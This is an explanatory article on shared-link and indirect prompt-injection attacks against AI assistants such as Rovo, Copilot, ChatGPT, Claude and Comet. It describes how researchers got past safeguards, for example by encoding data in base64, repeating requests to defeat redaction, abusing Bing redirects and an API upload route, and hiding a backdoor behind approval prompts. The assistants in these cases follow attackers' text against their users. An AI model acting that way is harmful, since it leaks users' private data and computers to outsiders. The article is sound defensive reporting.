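# Shared-link attacks on AI assistants: how one crafted URL can affect many users

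## What a shared-link attack is

In a shared-link attack, the same crafted web address (URL) can make many users' AI assistants act against them. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Atlassian's Rovo answer questions, read web pages and, with permission, search the user's mail and files. The attacker's instructions are either in the link itself or on the page the assistant reads. Both versions depend on prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from someone other than the user as if it were the user's instruction.

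Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), a write-up by a data-security firm, describes what could happen when a logged-in employee clicked a crafted link to Atlassian's real site. The link opened a chat with Rovo, the AI assistant built into Atlassian's workplace products. The chat already contained a request written by the attacker, and Rovo carried it out without the employee typing anything. Rovo searched the company's documents, summarised what it found, and could then use its web research tool to post the result outside the company. It showed no warning, asked for no confirmation, and did not indicate that a link had started the chat.

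Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on July 8, 2026, a month before Varonis disclosed it publicly, according to The Hacker News (2026). Varonis sells security software and staged the attack itself as a demonstration, but Atlassian's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real.

### The parts of a link, and who opens it

Four parts of a URL matter here. The *host* is the name of the site, and the *path* identifies a page on it. The *query* follows a question mark and contains values for the page to use, such as `servings=4` on a recipe site. The *fragment* follows a hash sign and usually marks a place on the page to scroll to. A browser sends the path and query to the server but not the fragment, although code running on the page can read it.

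A URL's query usually holds a number or a search term, but it can also hold a paragraph of English, with spaces and punctuation replaced by codes that few people would bother to decode. If an assistant's website copies the query into the chat box, anyone can write a prompt and share it as a link. These pre-filled links have legitimate uses, such as passing a good prompt to a colleague. In the Rovo case, the host and path were Atlassian's own and the query held the attack, so a victim who followed the usual anti-phishing advice to check which site a link goes to would have been reassured.

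The effect of a link also depends on whether a person or an assistant opens it. When a person clicks, the browser sends the request from their device with the cookies it holds for the host. A site where they are already logged in therefore recognises them, which is why one click was enough for Rovo. When an assistant fetches a page, a program makes the request, often from the provider's servers and without the person's cookies for that site. The program then converts the page to text and passes it to the model. No human looks at the page first, and the text can include words that a visitor would never notice.

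A fetch of this kind can also leave no trace in the victim's own records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent in which the data left from the provider's side. The user's browser history and the employer's monitoring of the user's computer might not have recorded it. Opening and fetching are harder to tell apart when an assistant is inside a browser, because it can read whatever page the person already has open.

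### Why text on a page can act as a command

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long sequence of text, all in ordinary language. Conventional software keeps commands and data apart by design. With language models, developers mark the pieces with labels and separators, which helps, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) these markers create no hard security boundary.

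*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that labels marking the source of a passage can have little effect inside a model, where the passage's style matters much more. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels (system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and the output of a tool such as a web page). They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage had. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. It gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were right, 83% when the researchers removed the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text.

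The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion about sources to 70% in the group with the most.

Not every command on a web page works. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a page that contained a hidden order to upload a secret file. Over 100 attacks, a plain fake user command succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70% on all of them. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well resist this trick. The researchers worry that models refuse attacks they memorised in training but cannot reliably tell where text came from. If so, training a model against one disguise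 may not protect it against the next.

Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that models of the present design cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly. It compares them to computers that keep code and data in the same memory, where an attacker can supply data that the machine then runs as code. Such a proof leaves open how rare developers can make successful attacks, and it covers only designs that do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests such a separation, with different channels for the developer's instructions, the user's input and the model's answer, and reports better resistance on two small models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation as a worthwhile goal but unlikely to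 be enough, since false data can misdirect an agent even if the agent does not follow instructions in it.

Pre-filled links add a problem that separating text by source would not solve. The link puts the attacker's text in the user's chat box, so the model receives it labeled as the user's, and even a model that tracked sources perfectly would mistake it for the user's words.

### What an assistant can reach

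The damage depends on what the assistant can access. A *session* is one conversation or task, run with the user's login and permissions. An instruction that takes effect in a session can make the assistant use anything the user could use through it.

A *connector* is a permission that lets the assistant read or act in another service, such as mail or file storage. When Varonis asked Rovo what it could read, Rovo listed Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 alongside Atlassian's own products. Connectors exist for more than 50 platforms. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by the security firm Zenity that depended on a connector. Zenity placed a document containing a hidden prompt in a user's Google Drive. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, ChatGPT found the hidden prompt and,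 instead of giving a summary, searched the drive for passwords to other software and sent them to an outside server.

*Persistent memory* is the set of notes that an assistant keeps about a user and reads again in later sessions. ChatGPT's memory is on by default, and the security firm Tenable found that ChatGPT shares it between conversations and considers it before each response. An attacker who gets text stored in memory (memory poisoning) no longer needs the original page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the part of the agent they target and by how long they take effect, separating those that end with the session from those that carry over into later ones. Filters on a model's input and output suit an agent with memory much less well than a model that answers once and keeps nothing, because the harmful text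 may have reached the agent weeks earlier.

*Exfiltration* means sending a user's private data to the attacker. An ordinary web request is enough, because the requested address can contain the data. PromptArmor, another security firm, demonstrated this in a separate attack on Rovo that used instructions placed in a document. Rovo opened an address on the attacker's site with the private data added to the end of the address, and the site recorded the request, as web servers routinely do. A user who returned to the chat later saw normal output.

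### The 2023 paper behind the idea

The idea that a web page could attack an assistant's user dates from February 2023. Before then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for prompt injection placed in content that the assistant reads, such as a web page, rather than typed into the chat.

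Part of the researchers' evidence came from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers hid instructions in the code of web pages on their own computers, then let the chatbot read the pages from the browser's sidebar. Bing Chat coaxed the user into giving a real name, pushed a phishing offer, and misreported search results. In most cases it kept following the hidden instructions for the rest of the conversation.

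The paper also describes tests of possible future attacks, which the researchers ran on mock applications they built with GPT-4 and an earlier model. To test persistence, they gave one application a simple notebook, and planted text led the model to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes, which restarted the attack. The payload was harmless and made the application talk like a pirate. To test spread, they used a mock email assistant, which read a poisoned message, looked up the contacts in the user's address book and forwarded the message to them, as a computer worm would. The researchers expected some attacks to target individuals and others to target "masses of people".

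These results are now dated, and they were limited even at the time. The researchers used mock tools that returned prepared content, planted nothing on the public web, and gave no success rates. They also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant in which a serious flaw of this kind was found two years later. Their forecasts have held up better than their test setup. The notebook they had to build themselves is now a standard feature of ChatGPT.

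### Three conditions

Indirect prompt injection covers far more than links, and plenty of dangerous links have nothing to do with assistants. In a shared-link attack an assistant follows the attacker's text, and three conditions hold:

1. **Same link.** The link is the same for all victims. The attacker writes it once and changes nothing from one person to the next.
2. **No knowledge.** The attacker needs to know nothing about the victim: no name, no employer, no idea of what is in the files.
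3. **Victim's session.** The victim's own session supplies the access. The attacker never logs in and steals no password.

The last condition describes a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that has legitimate authority and misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks for this reason.

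RovoBlast meets all three, though it nearly missed one. Addresses in Rovo normally contain an identifier for the user's organisation. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, points out that an attacker could leave it empty, and Atlassian would then send each visitor to their own default organisation. If Atlassian had required the identifier, the attacker would have had to find out each company's identifier and make a separate link for it. Each link would still have worked on many colleagues at once, so "same" and "no knowledge" are partly matters of degree.

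### Cases at the boundary

Suppose an attacker writes a pre-filled link for one victim, a finance director, that tells the assistant to look for papers on a merger the attacker has heard about. As before, the director's session supplies the access. But the link is useless against anyone else and depends on inside knowledge, so it fails both the *same link* and *no knowledge* conditions. The technique is the same as in a shared-link attack, and the same fix would stop it. This attack falls outside the definition because the attacker has to do new work for each victim.

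EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder to classify. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*, the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient does not have to click on anything. Later, the recipient asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions, and adds to its answer an image whose address contains confidential data. When the recipient's program loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker. The research firm Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the details came out on June 11.

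EchoLeak meets the *victim's session* condition. It fails *same link* because no link delivers the instructions, and the attack uses a URL only to send the data out. It narrowly fails *no knowledge* because the attacker needs each target's email address, whereas a link on a public page can reach people the attacker knows nothing about.

Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" against a production system. That is a strong word for a laboratory demonstration with no known use against a real customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the American government's vulnerability database. After Microsoft patched the flaw, TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reported three more of the same family, collectively named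 ReLeak. Microsoft has patched these too, and they also have no known victims.

Some malicious links lead to a real assistant's website but deceive only the human reader. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG* describes a flaw, present until the end of March 2025, that let attackers put harmful image files into shared ChatGPT conversations and use them for phishing. An attacker could use the same link for every reader without knowing anything about them. However, this attack does not meet the *victim's session* condition, because readers themselves hand over whatever the phishing page gains, such as a password, and no assistant acts on the attacker's behalf.

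An ordinary share link can also do harm without containing an attacker's prompt, if someone publishes a ChatGPT conversation by link and the link spreads further than they intended. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that anyone who has such a link can read the conversation and pass it on. The links have no expiry date and are not restricted to particular accounts, according to Estado de Minas' *Um simples link compartilhado escondia um risco no ChatGPT* (2026). This case meets none of the three conditions. The victim is the owner of the conversation, so every victim has a different link, and a snooper must first obtain that link. The access comes from the owner's decision to publish, not from anybody's session. The conversation leaks, but no assistant acts against its user.

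A flaw from October 2026 meets all three conditions but does not belong in this category. Goyal (2026) reports in *Do the Math* that researchers at the security firm Parameter built a shared ChatGPT conversation that ran their code in the browser of any logged-in user who opened it. The code could list the user's conversations, read private ones and send their contents to an outside server. The same link would have worked on everyone, the researchers did not need to know anything about the victim, and all the access came from the victim's session. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26, eight days after it was reported, and Parameter found no sign that anyone had used it.

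The flaw was in how the web page isolated a preview and a mathematical graph from the rest of the site. The attack did not use prompt injection, in which a model follows a false instruction in text it reads. Ordinary web engineering fixed the flaw, and can fix such flaws completely. No one can yet promise a complete fix for prompt injection in a model that receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text.

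## Links that carry the attacker's prompt

A pre-filled link carries its prompt in the URL's query string, often in a parameter named `q`. Another program or a browser shortcut can use the link to pass the assistant a question, which saves typing. Some websites also put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which Microsoft has studied.

Products differ in what happens once the page has loaded. On Claude's website, the prompt stays in the text box until the user presses Enter, which gives the user a chance to read it. Microsoft's Copilot used to run the prompt immediately, as if the user had submitted it. On a site that does this, the victim only has to click the link, and the assistant is already carrying out the prompt by the time it appears on the screen.

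Varonis calls attacks through this feature *parameter-to-prompt injection*. A parameter is a named value in a URL's query. The firm has found the same weakness in three products since January 2026 but was not the first to report it.

### ChatGPT and a fix that failed

In April 2025, ChatGPT's website also ran pre-filled prompts on page load. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes how one click on a crafted link could change the chatbot's behaviour or make it save something to memory. Other values in the link let the attacker choose the model and switch on web search. The prompt could also be short and harmless-looking, such as a request to summarise a web page that contained the real instructions.

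OpenAI took 87 days to fix the problem. Tenable reported it on April 15 and wrote again on April 21. OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users on April 22 and had extended it to everyone by April 30. On May 6 Tenable found that the attack still worked, and on May 8 OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. OpenAI was still working on the problem in June, and at the end of that month Tenable said it would publish in two weeks. OpenAI announced its second fix on July 11, three days before the planned publication date.

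The second fix uses the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, which browsers attach to a request to indicate whether it started on the same site or a different one. An ordinary web page cannot forge this header, so ChatGPT can distinguish a link on another site from one on its own and decline to submit the outside link's prompt automatically. This approach doesn't depend on judging whether the text is malicious, which models do unreliably. Tenable's timeline ends with OpenAI's announcement and lists no retest, so the evidence that the second fix worked is OpenAI's own statement.

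### Reprompt: instructions that arrive after the click

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Varonis disclosed it in January 2026, by which time Microsoft had patched it. The version that companies buy, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not vulnerable to it. The attack had three stages:

1. **The click.** The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real site. The browser supplied the victim's login, and Copilot ran the prompt in the address.
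2. **The first request.** The prompt asked Copilot to open an address on the attacker's server, with a detail about the user inserted into that address.
3. **The follow-up.** The attacker's server replied with a new instruction. Copilot followed it, opened another address containing another answer, and received another instruction.

Copilot had two safeguards against the second stage. It usually refused to open an address unless it had a good reason to, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it. Varonis got past the first safeguard by making the request look like part of a harmless task. The second safeguard covered only the first request in a series. In one test, Varonis asked Copilot to send a made-up secret phrase twice. Copilot removed the phrase the first time but sent it the second time. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to make Copilot faster.

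In the demonstration, the server requested the user's local time, then the city and country, then everything Copilot had learned about the user, and finally a summary of the user's last conversation. An attacker could also base each question on the previous answer. For example, after learning that the victim worked in a particular industry, the attacker could ask about that work. This lets an attacker send everyone the same link and still tailor the theft to each person. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab, because the session was still valid.

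It also limits what anyone can learn from the link. A security tool that decoded the address would find an instruction to contact an outside server and follow its instructions, which is suspicious enough to justify blocking the link. But the server's later instructions are not in the address, so an investigator could not tell from the link what the attacker had taken. Varonis adds that monitoring software on the user's device would miss the theft for the same reason. Microsoft was better placed to detect it, since Copilot received every instruction and sent every answer.

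### SearchLeak: three flaws, each useless alone

Five months later, Varonis found a related attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, a more limited part of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It searches a company's emails, meetings and files, but it could not open web pages. An attacker could make it find a confidential email but could not simply tell it to send the email somewhere. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how the researchers used three separate flaws to get data out anyway.

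The search page accepted a query in its URL. Microsoft intended the query for ordinary search terms, but Copilot treated it as instructions. Varonis used this to make Copilot find an email and write an answer containing an image tag, the web code that makes a browser load a picture. The picture's URL included the email's title.

**Early rendering.** The browser requests the picture as soon as it reads the tag and, as in EchoLeak, the request carries the data out. To prevent this, Microsoft had the page wrap each finished answer in a code block, which makes a browser display tags as plain text. But Copilot's answers appear on the screen as the model writes them, and until an answer was finished, the page treated the tag as a real one. The browser had therefore sent its request before the page added the code block. This kind of flaw is called a *race condition*, because the outcome depends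 on which of two events happens first.

**A trusted server that fetches on request.** Microsoft had another protection, a *content security policy*, which is a site's list of the places from which the browser may load pictures and other material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's search engine Bing was. Bing's search-by-image feature takes the address of a picture, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture. So Varonis had the browser send Bing a request that contained the attacker's address, with the email's title inside it. The policy allowed the browser to contact Bing and did not restrict what Bing's servers did next. When they tried to fetch the picture, the attacker's server recorded the title. Making a trusted server send a request on an attacker's behalf is called *server-side request forgery*.

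The attack needed all three flaws. Without the prompt, an outsider could not have put an image tag into Copilot's answer. The tag would have arrived as harmless text without the early rendering. If Bing had not fetched addresses on request, the browser would have refused to contact the attacker's server, and the data would not have leaked.

The last two flaws are types that web developers have known about for years. By themselves they gave an attacker little here, because an outsider could not write anything into the page until pre-filled prompts made that possible. Microsoft could have stopped this particular chain by fixing any of the three flaws, but if it had left the prompt flaw unfixed, an attacker could have looked for another way to exploit it. Microsoft has not said which flaws it fixed. It classes the vulnerability as command injection, which fits the prompt flaw best.

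The example that Varonis published in full took the subject line of one email. That alone can do real damage, since some services put login codes there. Varonis says the attack could reach much more, including meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans, because Copilot searches with all of the user's permissions. The victim would have seen Copilot working for a moment and then perhaps a strange answer.

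#### Why the severity scores differ

Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated June 4, eleven days before Varonis published the details. Microsoft rates the flaw "critical" on its own severity scale, but 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard. Its score in the US government's National Vulnerability Database is 7.5 (high).

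Both scores come from the same formula, which combines eight judgements about a flaw. A vulnerability tracker's page, also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), shows that seven of the eight are identical, including that the attack works over a network, is not complicated, needs no account on the victim's system, and can expose a great deal of confidential data. The only difference is that Microsoft lists the attack as requiring someone besides the attacker to do something, while the database lists it as not requiring this. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) also reports this difference.

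Microsoft's answer fits the attack better, because the victim has to click a link. The database's analysts entered their score on June 8, a week before Varonis explained how the attack worked. Microsoft's one-sentence public description does not mention a click, which may be why the analysts thought none was necessary. Companies often use these scores to decide which patches to install first, but the disagreement had little practical effect here because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

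### RovoBlast and CometJacking

The RovoBlast attack on Atlassian's Rovo needed very little ingenuity to get past safeguards, unlike Reprompt and SearchLeak. Varonis did not have to repeat requests or send follow-up instructions from a server, and it describes Rovo's guardrails against untrusted prompts as "almost non-existent". The attack sent data out through Rovo's own web research tool, which can take many steps without asking the user, so it could complete the whole theft in one run. The theft would have looked much like ordinary research in the company's logs. Companies could not avoid the risk by uninstalling Rovo, because Atlassian does not let customers remove it completely.

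Varonis demonstrated the theft of Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. Confluence and Jira are Atlassian products, but SharePoint is Microsoft's. The flaw in Atlassian's assistant therefore exposed files that customers kept with Microsoft, and Microsoft could not have fixed the cause.

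In RovoBlast, the user only clicked a link to Atlassian's own site. Atlassian told SecurityWeek that an attack requires a user to "provide untrusted content with a prompt injection to Rovo", compared the problem to phishing, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. This describes RovoBlast poorly, though it would be a fair description of an attack in which someone uploads a poisoned document.

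Varonis relates RovoBlast to the "lethal trifecta", software developer Simon Willison's term for a dangerous combination in an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Rovo had all three. SearchLeak complicates this test because Copilot Enterprise Search could not reach the internet, yet the data got out through the browser and Bing. A company that relies on the test has to count every route by which data can leave, including routes outside the assistant.

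CometJacking is an earlier attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. LayerX, a browser-security firm, found that a link could contain a prompt for the assistant and a second value that made the assistant search its memory of the user instead of the web. That memory held material from tasks the assistant had helped with, such as an email it had rewritten or an appointment it had made. If the user had connected a mail account or calendar, the assistant could search those too. LayerX made one link that copied all the messages in a connected mail account and another that took calendar invitations.

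Perplexity had a check meant to stop private data from leaving. LayerX bypassed it by having the assistant convert the data to base64, a standard way of writing any data in a limited set of characters. Anyone can convert base64 back, but the check did not recognise the converted data as private. Any filter that looks for recognisable private data has this weakness when the assistant it guards can rewrite text on request.

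LayerX reported the flaw on August 27, 2025. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A Perplexity spokesperson later told TIME that the report had been poorly worded. LayerX did not mention a fix in its account.

### Claudy Day: when waiting for Enter is not enough

Claude's website waited for the user to press Enter before submitting a prompt from a link, but *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) shows why this failed to protect users. Luz works for Oasis Security, which sells software for controlling what AI agents can access.

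The text box did not display certain HTML tags (the markup used to write web pages) in a pre-filled prompt, or any words inside those tags, but Claude received the full prompt. A user could read a request to summarise the news, press Enter, and unknowingly send a second request that the box had not shown. The full prompt appeared in the conversation only after it was sent, when Claude might already have acted on it. Reading a prompt before sending it therefore only works as a precaution if the box shows the whole prompt.

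Luz then looked for a way to get data out of a Claude chat with no connectors. Several attempts failed. Claude refused to open suspicious-looking addresses, and its tool for opening web pages was not available at the start of a conversation. Claude could run code, but that code could contact only a short list of approved hosts, including Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude.

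Luz's first idea was to have Claude send the stolen text to the API as a message from the attacker's account. This did not work because Anthropic does not let account holders read back messages sent from their accounts. Uploading the text to the API's file storage did work. The hidden prompt contained a key to the attacker's account. Claude searched the user's past conversations for one about health, saved the text in a file, and uploaded it to the attacker's storage. As with Bing in SearchLeak, the approved host was genuine but would accept data for an attacker.

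Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Oasis published its findings on March 18, 2026. Two other problems took longer: the upload route and a redirect on Anthropic's website that could disguise where a link led. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a shorter account updated on May 27, describes Anthropic as still working on both.

Oasis Security then found that Anthropic's desktop app sent the prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter, whereas the website only filled in the text box. *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes links that open the app directly, much as a `mailto:` link opens a mail program. The prompt appeared in the conversation, but the app collapsed long messages to their first lines, so an attacker could start with something innocent and hide the rest.

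The desktop app also made the attack more dangerous, because many people install extensions that let Claude read and change files on their computer. Such an extension may ask the user to approve each change. Oasis got around this with a hidden instruction to add the attacker's code to any program the user later asked for in the same session. The approval request then looked normal, and running the finished program gave the attacker a connection to the computer.

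Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321 of the app, which waits for the user to send the prompt. Besides Oasis, another researcher had independently reported the same flaw to Anthropic. Oasis says Anthropic has also dealt with the misleading redirect, but it mentions no fix for the upload route, which it describes as still working.

### HashJack: an instruction the website never receives

All the links so far lead to an assistant's own website or app, or address an assistant built into a browser. A company could in principle watch for links to Copilot or Rovo that contain long prompts. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) describes an attack that could use a link to any genuine website, such as a bank's. Simonovich is a researcher at Cato Networks, which sells network security.

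The attack puts the instruction in the URL's fragment, which browsers do not send to the site, so the bank's server receives a normal request and returns its normal page. Nothing unusual appears in the bank's logs or in the traffic to the bank that a company's network filters inspect. But some browsers gave their built-in assistants the page's full address, including the fragment. When the user asked a question about the page, the assistant also read the attacker's instruction.

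Simonovich also writes that fragments never leave the browser. Browsers don't send them to the website, but the assistants he tested run on their providers' servers, so the provider received the text even though the bank did not.

He tested six kinds of harm using demonstration sites, and the results depended on what each assistant was able to do:

- **Comet** was the most exposed, because its assistant can act without the user. When the user of a mock banking site asked about a loan, Comet sent the customer's name, account number, transaction history and contact details to an outside server in the background.
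- **Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser** gave misleading answers, including false financial news, a changed medicine dose and a fake support number. It asked for confirmation before opening a link.
- **Gemini in Google's Chrome browser** gave misleading answers too, but Chrome often turned the attacker's links into Google searches, which made them less direct.

The attack failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser and on Claude for Chrome. Simonovich told Help Net Security that Claude for Chrome had no direct access to the fragment (*New "HashJack" attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*). This suggests a simple remedy, which is to withhold the fragment so the assistant never receives the attacker's instructions.

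RovoBlast only requires the victim to click a link, but a HashJack victim must also ask the assistant something while the page is open and, in most of the scenarios, then believe the answer or follow a link in it. Simonovich expects these extra steps to make widespread use unlikely. Only the attack on Comet used the victim's access to take data. In Edge and Chrome, the assistant gave the user false information, which is closer to phishing, though it came from a source the user had reason to trust.

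The three companies reacted differently to the same report. Microsoft confirmed the problem within a month and reported a fix on October 27, 2025. Google marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Simonovich says Google regards the effect as social engineering and does not count control over a model's output as a security vulnerability. Chrome was still unfixed when he published on November 25.

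Simonovich first reported HashJack to Perplexity on July 30. On August 19, Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for others, closed the case as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify any security impact. LayerX's report on CometJacking received the same verdict soon afterwards. Simonovich sent more examples, and in October Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the HashJack report and raised it to the highest priority. The final fix followed on November 18. The "Not Applicable" verdict on CometJacking is therefore weak evidence that the flaw was harmless, though the HashJack reversal does not prove LayerX right.

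### Fixes and signs of real use

The table lists the attacks in the order in which researchers reported or published them, with the undated Claude Desktop flaw after its predecessor.

| Attack | Product | What the researchers reached | Reported or published | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT link | ChatGPT website | Control of the chat, including what it saved to memory | Reported April 15, 2025 | First fix failed; second announced July 11, 2025 |
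| HashJack | Comet, Copilot in Edge, Gemini in Chrome | Data on the open page (Comet); misleading answers (all three) | Reported July 30 to August 23, 2025; published November 25 | Edge October 27; Comet November 18; Chrome unfixed at publication |
| CometJacking | Comet | Connected mail and calendar | Reported August 27, 2025 | No date given by LayerX |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Location, personal details, summary of the last conversation | Published January 2026 | By publication |
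| Claudy Day | Claude website | Past conversations | Published March 18, 2026 | Hidden text fixed before publication |
| Claude Desktop link | Claude desktop app | Past conversations; with an extension, the computer itself | Undated | Version 1.1.2321 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email titles, with other mail and files in reach | Published June 15, 2026 | By June 4, 2026 |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian Rovo | Confluence, Jira and SharePoint content | Published August 7, 2026 | Before publication |

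None of the researchers reports finding these attacks used against real victims, but researchers mostly see their own tests, so they could have missed real attacks. The providers could search their records for suspicious links, but of the advisories and statements on these flaws, only Microsoft's on SearchLeak addresses whether attackers exploited them. Microsoft marks SearchLeak as not exploited but doesn't explain how it checked. The vulnerability tracker's page lists a public exploit for SearchLeak, but the entry is an archive of a Chinese technology newsletter that mentioned the flaw.

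The evidence that the flaws existed is much better. Every firm that found one sells security products and benefits from alarming headlines, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Atlassian and Perplexity each changed their products in response to at least one of these reports. CometJacking has the least support, since Perplexity disputed the report and no outside researcher has publicly reported repeating the attack.

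It is less clear how reliably the attacks worked. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so a successful demonstration might be the first attempt or the fiftieth. Luz writes that the Claude upload worked "consistently", and Varonis writes that one click was "usually" enough for Rovo to retrieve and summarise sensitive data. None of the reports, including those on the other attacks, gives an attack success rate.

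## Links that lead the assistant to a page with hidden instructions

A pre-filled link has the attacker's instructions in its address, where a filter can look for them. An attacker can also put the instructions on a web page, such as a news article or a Reddit thread, and share a link with an ordinary address. The attack takes effect only when an assistant reads the page. The attacker doesn't need to own the page, since many sites let strangers post comments.

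### From request to answer

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes how ChatGPT read web pages at the time:

1. ChatGPT called a tool that downloads a page, either because the user had supplied an address or because the model decided it needed one.
2. The tool handed the page to a second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT.
3. SearchGPT read the page and wrote a reply.
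4. ChatGPT gave the user that reply as it stood, or reworked it to fit the question. The reply became part of the conversation.

The second model, SearchGPT, was a precaution. Tenable found it very easy to hijack, but it had no access to the user's memories or earlier messages, so an instruction on a page could not make it reveal them. Tenable checked this with a stored memory that asked for emojis in every answer, and SearchGPT did not follow it.

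The researchers got around this precaution by making SearchGPT end its reply with a new instruction. That instruction then appeared on ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, and ChatGPT, which unlike SearchGPT had the user's private information, followed it. A bug in how the website displayed code hid the instruction from the user. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT added images to its answer, and the requests for those images carried private data to the researchers' server.

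OpenAI's link check should have blocked those requests, but it trusted Bing links, and Bing's search results use links that redirect to other sites. An attacker can't alter these links to add stolen data, so the researchers got one test page per letter of the alphabet into Bing's index and had ChatGPT spell out the data one link at a time. They did most of this work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks also worked on GPT-5. OpenAI has fixed some of the flaws.

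#### Text that only the machine receives

A program converts the downloaded page into text before the model reads it. A page has many places for words that visitors never see. The server sends *headers*, lines of technical information, ahead of the page itself. Developers leave comments in the code, and metadata describes the page to search engines. A site can also hide a sentence by making it white on white, too small to read, or placing it beyond the edge of the screen.

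Which hidden instructions reach the model depends on how the page is converted before the model reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared four common forms. Plain text is what remains after a program strips out the page's code. It has no headers, but it includes white-on-white sentences, which look like any others because the colour was set in the code. The page's HTML keeps the comments and the styling, and the raw response also keeps the headers. A snapshot of the page as a browser renders it keeps some information about what is visible.

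If developers strip the code, they remove the evidence that somebody hid a sentence. Keeping the code gives the model that evidence, but also gives it text from more hiding places.

An assistant can reach a page with hidden instructions when its user asks for a summary of the page, an agent opens it during a task, a chat program fetches a preview, or a search returns it. The user chooses the page only in the first case.

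### Summaries: one comment in a Reddit thread

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe another attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent. They found that Comet passed part of the open web page straight to its model without separating it from the user's request.

In their demonstration, a Reddit comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. A user opened the thread and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page. The assistant then did the following without any more input:

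1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It started a new login to Perplexity with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code to the user.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the original comment.

The attacker only had to read the replies to take over the user's Perplexity account.

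The *same-origin policy* in browsers stops scripts on one website from reading a user's data on another. Without it, any page could read the mail of a visitor logged in to Gmail. The policy didn't stop this attack because no script on Reddit accessed Gmail. The assistant opened Gmail itself, as the user could have done, and took the code back to Reddit.

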